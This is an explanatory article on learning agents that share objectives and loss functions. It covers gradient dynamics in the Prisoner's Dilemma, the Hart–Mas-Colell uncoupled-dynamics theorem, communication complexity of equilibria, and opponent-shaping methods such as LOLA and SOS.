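# Sharing Objectives and Loss Functions Among Learning Agents

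## What does it mean for learning agents to share their objectives?

Learning agents are programs that improve through experience. They share objectives when they exchange information about what they are trained to achieve, or adopt part of one another's goals. For example, two firms' pricing programs might exchange the firms' production costs, or two delivery robots with different owners might each count the other's delays as partly their own. The subject draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers study when sharing produces cooperation and what prevents an agent or its owner from sharing a false objective.

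### Agents, losses and games

In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on the results. Its policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning, which *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes as a feedback loop in which the agent acts on its current policy, receives a reward from its environment and updates the policy accordingly. The agent's objective is the quantity that these updates push up or down. Researchers call it a reward or payoff if higher is better and a loss if lower is better, so a loss is a reward with the sign reversed. The person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts is called its principal.

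Many of these agents learn by following a gradient. A policy has parameters, which may be a single probability or the billions of weights in a neural network. The gradient measures how fast the objective changes as each parameter increases. A gradient learner computes or estimates these rates, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves its objective, and repeats. For one learner with a fixed loss, this usually ends at a point where no small change reduces the loss.

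Several learners together form a game, which consists of a set of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) defines a version for gradient learners, in which each player controls its own block of parameters and has a smooth loss that depends on everyone's parameters. Because of that dependence, the convergence guarantee for a single learner no longer holds. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a small example in which one player controls the number x and has the loss xy, while the other controls y and has the loss −xy. Even when both follow their own gradients exactly, they circle the point x = y = 0 and never reach it.

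*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games by whether the players have a common reward, rewards that sum to zero, so that one player's gain is another's loss, or mixed motives. Sharing objectives matters mostly in mixed-motive games, because a team with a common reward has only one objective to know, and a player in a two-player zero-sum game can work out the opponent's objective by reversing its own.

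A Nash equilibrium in a game is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no change would help one player without harming another. A Nash equilibrium need not be efficient. In a social dilemma, each agent's self-interested choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

### Two learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma

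The standard social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation to the 1 they each get from mutual defection. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) gives the general conditions. The payoff must be highest for a lone defector, followed by mutual cooperation,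 mutual defection and a lone cooperator, though the last two may be equal. Twice the payoff for mutual cooperation must also exceed the sum of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Here 6 exceeds 5, so agents that take turns exploiting each other get less than agents that cooperate steadily.

Now let two gradient learners play. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. Weighting the four cells of the table by their probabilities gives agent 1's expected payoff:

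V₁ = 1 − x + 4y − xy

V₁ changes with x at a rate of −(1 + y), which is negative for every possible y, so each update lowers agent 1's probability of cooperating. By symmetry, each update also lowers agent 2's. Suppose both begin at 0.9, where each expects a payoff of 2.89, and use a step size of 0.1. Their probabilities fall to 0.71, then 0.54, then 0.39, and reach zero at the seventh step, after which each expects a payoff of 1. Neither learner made a mistake, since every step improved its payoff given the other's probability of cooperating at the time.

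The same formula, with x and y exchanged, gives agent 2's payoff V₂, which changes with x at the rate 4 − y. For each unit of cooperation that agent 1 gives up, its own payoff rises by between 1 and 2 and agent 2's falls by between 3 and 4. Agent 1's own gradient leaves out the effect on agent 2, and sharing objectives is a way to supply it.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible in principle, because each agent can respond to what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, for instance, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Independent learners still tend not to cooperate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) tested two "naive" learners, each following only the gradient of its own return, in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given exact gradients and random starting points, the learners came to defect with high probability.

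This strong tendency has exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners who all played one another repeatedly. When all had the same learning rate (how large a step they take for a given gradient), the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely enough, it reached "generous tit-for-tat", which reliably returns cooperation and sometimes cooperates after a defection, and payoffs came close to the social optimum. In their model, cooperating more raises a selfish agent's payoff only if its partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Slow learners stayed responsive in this way long enough for the rest to benefit. So selfish learners can end up cooperating without sharing anything, though in this case it took a large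 and varied population, which two firms with one agent each do not have.

### Stating, handing over and mixing

The phrase "sharing an objective" covers three different acts.

An agent can *state* its objective in a message such as "my payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0" or "my cost is eight per unit". The recipient must then decide what to do with this description, which may be false.

An agent can also hand over its objective in a form that other agents can compute with, either the loss function itself or its gradients at the current parameters. A recipient that has V₂ can evaluate it at strategies nobody has played yet and work out the direction of agent 2's next update. The learner that Foerster and colleagues proposed uses derivatives of the other agent's value function to estimate how its own policy will alter the other's next learning step, and it chooses its update accordingly. This calculation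 also requires the other agent's policy parameters, or an estimate of them from observed behaviour, because the derivatives must be evaluated at specific parameter values.

Finally, an agent can include another agent's loss in its own, which is called loss *mixing*. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), agents train on weighted combinations of everyone's losses and adjust the weights as they learn.

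Stating an objective or handing it over changes what the recipient knows, while mixing objectives changes what the recipient is trained to optimize. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know the full payoff table, but each still does better by defecting. If each agent trains on the sum of the two payoffs, the rate of change with respect to x becomes 3 − 2y, which is positive for every y, so both learners move to full cooperation. Knowing the other agent's objective does not by itself give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, but it can help in games where the best choice depends on that objective or where an agent can influence the other's learning.

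This is also why access to other agents' rewards is a substantial assumption in an experiment. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, object that such access is often unrealistic and implicitly adds cooperation to the setting. In their alternative, an agent uses only its own reward. It predicts how the other player will respond to each action, then evaluates the situation from the other player's position using its own estimate of future reward. In two-player dilemmas, agents trained this way cooperated about as much as agents with shared rewards, and sometimes more. In place of shared rewards, the method requires both players to have the same actions and to rank the outcomes in the same order. This is a reasonable assumption for two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but much less so for a buyer and a seller.

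All three acts differ from sharing a policy or source code. An objective ranks outcomes but does not determine how the agent will act. In the repeated game, an agent with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 might play tit-for-tat or might always defect. A policy specifies how the agent currently acts without giving its reasons. If the agent is still learning, its next update will change the policy, and the objective indicates the direction of that change.

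Source code can reveal more than either, since it may contain the whole decision procedure. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in "open-source games", where each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. This visibility can resolve even the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) recall the classic solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Disclosing payoffs could not achieve this, because the cooperation depends on a visible commitment to act in a certain way. However, code is harder to interpret than a payoff table. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*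 (2022) proves that some designs that can fully see each other's procedures cooperate even though they look bound to defect.

### Claims, timing and owners

How informative a disclosure is depends on whether it could have been false. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) treats this as a matter of the rules of communication, which determine whether information is verifiable. If it is not, an agent can state a false objective as easily as a true one.

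Suppose an agent's payoff for defecting against a cooperator is either 5, as above, or only 2, and only the agent knows which. Economists call such private information the agent's type. An agent whose payoff is 2 does best to cooperate with a cooperator, because mutual cooperation gives it 3. An agent whose payoff is 5 would like others to believe it is 2, so that they cooperate and it can defect. If agents can make unverified claims, it can announce "2". Under verifiable disclosure, in the definition DiGiovanni and Clifton use, an agent presents a set of possible types that must contain the true one. The agent with 5 can present "5" or the uninformative "2 or 5", but never "2", so it can withhold its type but cannot lie about it. Their paper adds conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its type only to agents whose own commitments meet stated conditions.

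An agent can declare its objective once, before play begins, or share information throughout training. A single declaration suits an objective that stays fixed. Agents that share gradients usually do so continuously, because a gradient describes only the current parameters and is out of date after the next update. Continuous sharing also works when objectives change, but it requires many more messages and gives agents many more opportunities to misreport.

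The third distinction, between the agent's objective and the principal's interest, is the easiest to overlook. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers users, such as advertisers, who enter their key parameters into a bidding program that competes with other people's programs. In its model, a user has a true type s and declares p, which may differ from s. The agent learns to maximise the payoff implied by p, but the user's benefit depends on s. The paper shows that users often do better by declaring a false type. An agent may therefore disclose its loss function completely and verifiably without revealing its principal's interest, because it discloses p, not s. Other parties who have proof of what a program optimises know how it will learn, but not what its owner would accept in a negotiation or whether the owner will replace it next week.

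### Origins

Early research on distributed artificial intelligence had little need for such distinctions because it assumed that the machines' goals did not conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. They described encounters with payoff matrices and let agents make binding promises. Each agent lists the joint moves it would accept, and any joint move on every list can become the deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if each agent lists the outcomes worth 3 or more to it, the only outcome on both lists is mutual cooperation. The lists reveal something about the agents' preferences, but the binding promise prevents them from defecting afterwards.

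Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, proposed agents that communicate their desires and compromise. A page on early multi-agent research at Hebrew University traces this work from a 1985 paper to a 1994 book by Rosenschein and Zlotkin. They studied independently built machines, such as electronic assistants from rival manufacturers that must agree on a meeting time. Agents lying about their tasks soon became one of the main problems in this research.

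Reward design for collectives began with the opposite situation, in which one designer chooses every agent's reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which private reward each of many reinforcement learners should have so that their separate efforts raise a given "world utility", such as the quality of service across a communication network. They point out that the designer doesn't need mechanisms to elicit honesty, since no agent starts with an objective of its own to conceal.

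Researchers in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains neural-network policies in richer environments, began to study mixed-motive games seriously around 2017. Their games involve agents with conflicting interests, as in the negotiation work, but one research team normally writes and trains all the players, as in reward design. When Foerster and colleagues gave a learner exact access to its opponent's value function, or Gemp and colleagues let agents draw on one another's losses, the experimenters could guarantee that the information was true. Firms that deploy agents against one another have no experimenter to provide that guarantee.

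## Why might a learner need to know the other agents' objectives?

An agent can learn a lot without knowing the others' objectives. Each gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma above needed only its own payoffs and the other's current probability of cooperating. Game theorists call learning uncoupled when an agent's updates may depend on what the other agents do but not on their payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule of a certain broad kind leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Agents that want a guarantee of reaching equilibrium may therefore need information about one another's objectives, even if none of them cares how the others fare.

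### The theorem

Let x list the current strategies of all the players, for instance the probability with which each one plays its first action. A learning rule specifies how fast, and in which direction, each strategy changes at each x. The rule is uncoupled if player i's part of it has the form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x, uᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. The player may watch everything the others do, but it does not know why they do it. If its payoffs are the same in two games, it must move in the same way at the same x in both.

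Gradient ascent is uncoupled, and so is any rule by which a player shifts towards its best reply. The rule "move straight towards the equilibrium", by contrast, is coupled. It always converges, but a player has to know everyone's payoffs to follow it, because the position of the equilibrium depends on them.

Hart and Mas-Colell show that, for some families of games with exactly one Nash equilibrium each, no uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that depend smoothly on the current strategies and not on anything earlier. It also requires that small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. Even rules that lower a player's own payoff fail, because the theorem does not assume that players are rational. The family can be small, as its games can differ from one another by arbitrarily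 small changes in the payoffs.

### Three players who each want to mismatch the next

One proof uses a three-player game that the economist James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i receives aᵢ for playing A while the next player plays B, 1 for playing B while the next player plays A, and 0 if the two actions match. Every aᵢ is close to 1.

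Three players in a ring cannot all mismatch their neighbours, so in equilibrium they must randomise. Write xᵢ for the probability that player i plays A. Player 3 is willing to randomise only if its two actions pay the same, which means a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, or

x₁ = a₃ / (1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a₃, which is part of player 3's payoffs, and not on its own a₁. An uncoupled player 1 does not know a₃. Likewise, a₁ determines player 2's equilibrium strategy, and a₂ determines player 3's.

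In the base game, every aᵢ equals 1 and everyone plays A with probability ½ at equilibrium. Raising a₃ to 1.1 moves the equilibrium to (0.524, ½, ½), and a rule that converges in this second game must leave the players at rest there. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 must also stay put at (0.524, ½, ½) in the base game. Other values of a₃ near 1 give the same result for every x₁ near ½, so in the base game, if player 1 drifts away from ½ while the others are at ½, it does not move back. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, attribute this to the player's inability to distinguish its own game from nearby games in which its equilibrium strategy is different.

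Let dᵢ = xᵢ − ½ be player i's deviation from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the rates of change of the three deviations are approximately linear in the deviations, and a 3 × 3 matrix, the Jacobian, holds the coefficients. Its diagonal entries describe how each player responds to its own deviation, and by the argument above, all three are zero. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero. Their real parts give the rates at which the basic patterns of deviation grow or shrink. If every deviation died out exponentially, all the real parts would be negative and could not sum to zero. The equilibrium therefore cannot attract every nearby path in the way the theorem requires.

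Ordinary gradient learners, by contrast, return to ½ only if all three have deviated from it by exactly the same amount. In the base game, player 1's payoff rises with x₁ at the rate 1 − 2x₂, so the deviation d₁ = x₁ − ½ changes at the rate −2d₂, and the same pattern holds around the ring. The eigenvalues of this system are −2 and 1 ± i√3. The first governs equal deviations, which shrink to zero. The other two govern differences between the deviations, which grow in proportion to eᵗ as they rotate from player to player, until some probability reaches 0 or 1.

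The players could prevent this by disclosing one number each. If player 3 truthfully reports a₃, player 1 can move towards a₃/(1 + a₃) at a speed proportional to its distance from that value. If the others do the same, all three converge from any starting point. Disclosure lets player 1 find its equilibrium probability but gives it no selfish reason to play it, because at the equilibrium player 1 earns the same whatever it plays. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, ask why a player would choose exactly the probability that makes someone else indifferent.

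### Ways round the theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell list some families of games in which uncoupled rules do converge, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games (in which a single function tracks every player's gain from a change of action). They suggest that this is because a player who knows the game belongs to such a family already knows something about the others' payoffs, and in the zero-sum case knows everything about them.

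Randomness also helps players reach an equilibrium. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell) shows that random experimentation and a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. Other random procedures reach approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) describes the principle these procedures share. A player that notices it is doing badly switches to a random action rather than a better one, and the players keep changing actions until they reach a combination that nobody wants to leave. This is exhaustive search, and it can be very slow. With 30 players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random combination of actions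 has less than a one in a billion chance of being the equilibrium.

A third way around the theorem is to keep the learning deterministic but give the players more memory. The theorem assumes that only the strategies evolve. "Higher-order" learners also carry auxiliary variables, such as a running average of past payoffs, which they can use to forecast future payoffs. A player's response to its own deviation is still zero, but the auxiliary variables add their own diagonal entries to the Jacobian. These entries can be negative, which makes the sum of the eigenvalues negative. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, simulated the mismatching game with one player forecasting in this way and two ordinary gradient learners, and play converged. They also proved that, in games where payoffs are sums of pairwise interactions, every isolated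 equilibrium in which all players use all their actions has some uncoupled higher-order rule that converges to it from nearby starting points.

The rule has to suit the game. In a simplified calculation, each of the three gradient learners responds to a forecast of the next player's probability, which is its current value plus γ times its current rate of change. In the base game, the players converge if γ is greater than ¼, so they converge with γ = ½. Dividing all of player 1's payoffs by ten changes neither its preferences nor the equilibrium, but with γ still at ½ the players spiral outwards again, because player 1 now reacts too weakly. Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every linear higher-order gradient rule that converges in the mismatching game, some rescaling of one player's payoffs makes the equilibrium unstable.

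Toonsi and Shamma's 2026 paper extends the positive result to finite games that meet a regularity condition, as almost all do. It then shows a starker failure using two four-player games with identical payoff matrices. In one game, each player's payoff depends on the next player in a ring, while in the other, the players form two separate pairs. Under mild assumptions, no higher-order rule can be locally stable at the fully mixed equilibria of both games. A designer must therefore know something about who affects whom, and how strongly, before choosing a rule. Firms that build their agents separately may not know this unless they tell one another.

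### No-regret learning

Agents can also aim for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret is the average reward it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, minus the average reward it did earn. A no-regret learner drives its regret towards zero (or below it) however the other agents behave. A standard example is the exponential weights algorithm, which gives every action an initial weight of 1 and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is the reward that the action would have earned and η sets the learning speed. Roughgarden (2017) explains in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* that, with m actions and rewards between −1 and 1, expected regret falls below ε after a number of rounds proportional to (log m)/ε². The algorithm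 uses the agent's own rewards but no information about other agents' rewards.

If every player learns this way, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others played as before. The result follows directly from the definition of regret. If every player's average regret is at most ε, no player would have gained more than ε per round by playing one fixed action throughout, so the record of past play meets the equilibrium condition to within ε.

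Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated. Roughgarden's example is a traffic light at a crossing where two drivers meet. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each gets −5. Suppose each driver goes alone half the time, so each averages ½. A driver who always went while the other obeyed the light would average −2, and one who always stopped would get 0, so neither would gain by committing to a single action. Independent random choices could not produce this pattern, because both drivers would sometimes go at once.

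Hart and Mas-Colell draw from this contrast a half-serious "conservation law" that some coordination must be present, either in the equilibrium concept or in the way the players reach it. No-regret learners don't need to be told each other's objectives because the equilibrium they target already allows correlation. However, their guarantee covers only the average of past play. The strategies themselves may keep changing forever, which matters to anyone who needs to predict what the agents will do next. The guarantee also assumes that each agent's objective is fixed in advance, although an owner can sometimes profit by giving a no-regret agent a false one.

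### How much must the agents tell one another?

Suppose the agents want to find a Nash equilibrium and are willing to communicate. Each agent starts out knowing only its own payoff function, and they exchange messages under an agreed protocol until at least one of them knows an approximate equilibrium. The communication complexity of this problem is the number of bits that the best protocol needs in the worst case. This model does not limit computation, so a lower bound holds however much computing power the agents have, and it does not rest on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

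Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in games with n players and two actions each takes at least 2^(εn) bits of communication, even if the protocol may use randomness and sometimes fail. The bound still holds if a fraction ε of the players may act arbitrarily, and if the players form two camps and only communication between the camps is counted. The bound also applies to uncoupled learning, because players in effect announce their actions in each round, so a procedure that found approximate equilibria in few rounds would give a short protocol. Therefore no uncoupled procedure, including random search, can be fast in all large games.

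All the difficulty is in finding the equilibrium, since each player can check a proposed set of strategies against its own payoffs and reply with a single bit. The proof places the equilibrium at the end of a path through an exponentially large network. At each junction, one party has a long list of possible directions and the other has the position of the correct entry, so neither can follow the path alone. Babichenko and Rubinstein then build a game in which every approximate equilibrium reveals an end of such a path.

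Sharing full objectives does not reduce the communication these games require. With n players and two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of actions, and each player's payoff table needs an entry for every one. For 30 players, that is about 1.07 billion entries per player and 32 billion in all. With two players and N actions each, each table has N² entries. Roughgarden reports a later improvement that raises the lower bound on communication for this case to nearly N² bits, so in the worst case two agents can do little better than send a whole table.

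Most written objectives are much shorter than their payoff tables. Suppose each player has two actions and a payoff that is a sum of pairwise terms, one for each other player, as in Toonsi and Shamma's 2023 paper. Each term takes four numbers, so a player among 30 can disclose its entire objective in 116 numbers, and all 30 players can do so in 3,480. In the mismatching game, one number was enough. Whenever every objective can be described in a length polynomial in n, the agents can exchange descriptions, reconstruct the game and agree on an equilibrium with polynomial communication. The games behind the exponential bound must therefore have payoffs that cannot be compressed this much. This is a good reason to share a loss function as a formula or code. It also suggests that communication is a minor obstacle for a few agents with simple objectives. The constant in the exponent may also be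 very small, so the theorem does not rule out quick agreement among ten agents, for example.

Agents that know the whole game still have to compute an equilibrium, and nobody has found an algorithm that does this quickly for all games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, ask whether any learning rule, coupled or uncoupled, can have steps that are easy to compute and still converge in every game. No such rule is known. A 2023 theorem describes a game in which no rule converges to exactly the set of equilibria, but the result depends on a numerical coincidence in the game's payoffs and a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, players can converge if they pick an equilibrium and move directly toward it, but they must first find one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any rule with easy steps that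 converges in every game would imply a fast algorithm for computing equilibria. If they are right, complete and honest disclosure would remove the obstacle that Hart and Mas-Colell identified, but not the difficulty of computing an equilibrium.

### Reaching an equilibrium and doing well

In all these results the goal is equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be a poor outcome, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another example, from Roughgarden, Alice and Bob choose between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. Eating together at the Italian one is worth 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, eating together at the Thai one is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and eating alone is worth nothing to either. In one of the three equilibria, each goes to their own favourite with probability ⅔. Although both know both payoff functions, they then eat alone five times out of nine and expect ⅔ each, less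 than the 1 either would get if they always ate together at the other's favourite.

In the mismatching game, the equilibrium that uncoupled learners fail to reach also gives low payoffs. At (½, ½, ½) each player succeeds half the time, so the three together earn 1.5 per round. If two players choose A and one chooses B, two of the three succeed and the total is 2. If they took turns being the one who fails, each would average ⅔ instead of ½. The gradient learners also earn more by spiralling away from the equilibrium than they would by staying at it. Once the deviation common to all three has died away, their total payoff is 1.5 + d₁² + d₂² + d₃², where dᵢ is player i's remaining deviation from ½, so the total rises as they move further away. They would have earned less if they had disclosed their parameters and used them to converge.

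## What can a learner do with another agent's loss function?

A learner that knows another agent's loss function can predict that agent's next update and adjust its own behaviour to steer that update. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a potential partner. Foerster and colleagues brought it into multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2017 with a rule called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Like a naive learner, a LOLA learner optimises only its own objective.

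### The LOLA rule

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and expected payoffs V₁ and V₂, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. Write ∇₁ for a gradient with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for one with respect to θ₂. If agent 1 is a naive learner, it moves along ∇₁V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. If it is a LOLA learner, it tries to raise the payoff it will have after agent 2's next step:

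V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the update agent 2 would make as a naive learner with step size η. For a small step,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁.

The last term multiplies each change in agent 2's parameters by its effect on agent 1's payoff. Both factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives three terms:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁ + η(∇₁∇₂V₁)∇₂V₂.

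The first of the three terms is the naive gradient. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) labels the other two "shape" and "anticipate". In the shaping term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's parameters change agent 2's gradient, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from that change. The anticipation term adapts agent 1's policy to agent 2's expected update without trying to influence that update. Foerster and colleagues leave this term out of their rule.

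| Quantity | What agent 1 must know about agent 2 |
|---|---|
| ∇₁V₁, ∇₂V₁ and ∇₁∇₂V₁ | its parameters θ₂ |
| ∇₂V₂ (for anticipation) | its current gradient |
| ∇₁∇₂V₂ (for shaping) | θ₂ and its objective V₂, or the second derivatives of V₂ |
| η | its learning rule and step size |

An agent that shares only its current gradient lets others predict its next step. To influence that step, they also need to know how the gradient would change if they behaved differently, which they can work out from the full loss function.

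In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, shaping pushes agent 1 further towards defection. Agent 2's payoff changes with its probability of cooperating, y, at the rate −(1 + x), so the more agent 1 cooperates, the more agent 2 gains by defecting. The shaping term is −η(4 − x), which is negative for any probability x.

Repetition reverses the sign, because agent 1 can make its cooperation depend on agent 2's. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round, while agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability p and otherwise defects. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction py of the rounds, and the long-run average payoffs are

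V₁ = 1 − py + 4y − py² and V₂ = 1 − y + 4py − py².

At p = 0.2 and y = 0.5, V₁ changes with p at the rate −0.75, so a naive learner would copy less. But raising p also raises agent 2's gradient, at the rate 4 − 2y = 3, and each unit of extra cooperation from agent 2 raises V₁ by 3.6. The shaping term is therefore 10.8η. With η = 0.1 it is 1.08, which is larger than 0.75, so agent 1 copies more. If y is still 0.5 when p passes ⅓, agent 2's own gradient turns towards cooperation.

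### The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2017

Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round counted 4% less than the one before. Each agent lost 1 per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had exact gradients and second derivatives of both value functions.

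Over 50 training runs, LOLA learners ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Their average payoff per round was −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. When LOLA learners had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they played tit-for-tat 66% of the time. Nobody had programmed the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that its appearance surprised the researchers.

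A LOLA learner facing a naive one averaged −1.28, and its opponent averaged −1.54. Both did better than naive learners do against each other, though the LOLA learner gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order learner, which models its opponent as a LOLA learner. Against an ordinary LOLA learner, it averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA learners each averaged against each other. The researchers took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA would not set off an arms race.

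### When both agents shape

Two LOLA learners mispredict each other because each models the other as a naive learner. These errors did no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* gives a simple game in which they do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push with forces x and y. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, so each would like to push forwards while the other gives way. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, and their average loss is zero. LOLA learners know both losses exactly and try to exploit this by pushing harder, each expecting the other to yield. With a step size of 0.1, they end at x + y = 4/3, where their average loss is 4/9, so both do worse than naive learners.

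The LookAhead rule drops the shaping term and keeps the anticipation term. From nearby starting points and with small enough steps, it provably converges to the game's stable fixed points, which are roughly the many-player counterpart of a minimum. However, LookAhead learners mostly defect in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) restores the shaping term, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks when the shaping term opposes the LookAhead direction or when the agents come close to a fixed point. SOS keeps the convergence guarantee. It played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA and brought the average loss in the tandem game to zero.

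An agent's owner may still prefer LOLA to SOS. When Hutter paired the two algorithms in the tandem game, the LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner. Two owners choosing between the algorithms face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both do better if they both choose SOS than if they both choose LOLA.

Another remedy is to correct the predictions. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (*COLA*, 2022) first considered ever higher orders of LOLA, in which each agent models the other as a learner one order below itself. If the sequence converges, the two agents end up with correct models of each other, but it doesn't always converge. In the tandem game with large steps, the prediction error was about a thousand times greater at the sixth order than at the first. Willi and colleagues then trained a pair of neural networks to output updates that are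 correct responses to each other. These consistent learners converged for a wider range of step sizes than LOLA, and in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma they came close to the best total payoff, though they didn't play tit-for-tat.

Willi and colleagues proved that learners can move away from stable fixed points even when their updates are mutually consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's update. Researchers had suspected that LOLA learners do this because they mispredict each other. Accurate knowledge of another agent's loss and learning rule therefore does not guarantee stable learning when both agents use it to influence each other's learning.

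### Shaping without the other agent's loss

Competitors seldom share their parameters and losses, so later research has tried to do without them. Foerster and colleagues first had each agent fit a model of the other's policy to its observed actions. They tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents earn a point for every coin they collect on a grid, but an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners collected were of their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they used fitted models. Naive learners took coins of either colour. The fitted policy replaces θ₂ in the rule, but the shaper still needs V₂.

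Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, uses estimates of what the other agents value. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out its formula, which works for more than two agents. The advantage of an action, for a given agent, is how much better that agent can expect to do after it than on average. In learning from its action at time t, agent i replaces its own advantage Aᵢ(t) with

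Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏAᵢ(k)] Aⱼ(t),

where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times, β sets the strength of shaping and γ discounts events that lie further back. If recent play has gone well for agent i, the sum in brackets is positive and the agent learns to favour actions that help the others. If play has gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. The result resembles tit-for-tat and needs no second derivatives, but agent i must still estimate Aⱼ.

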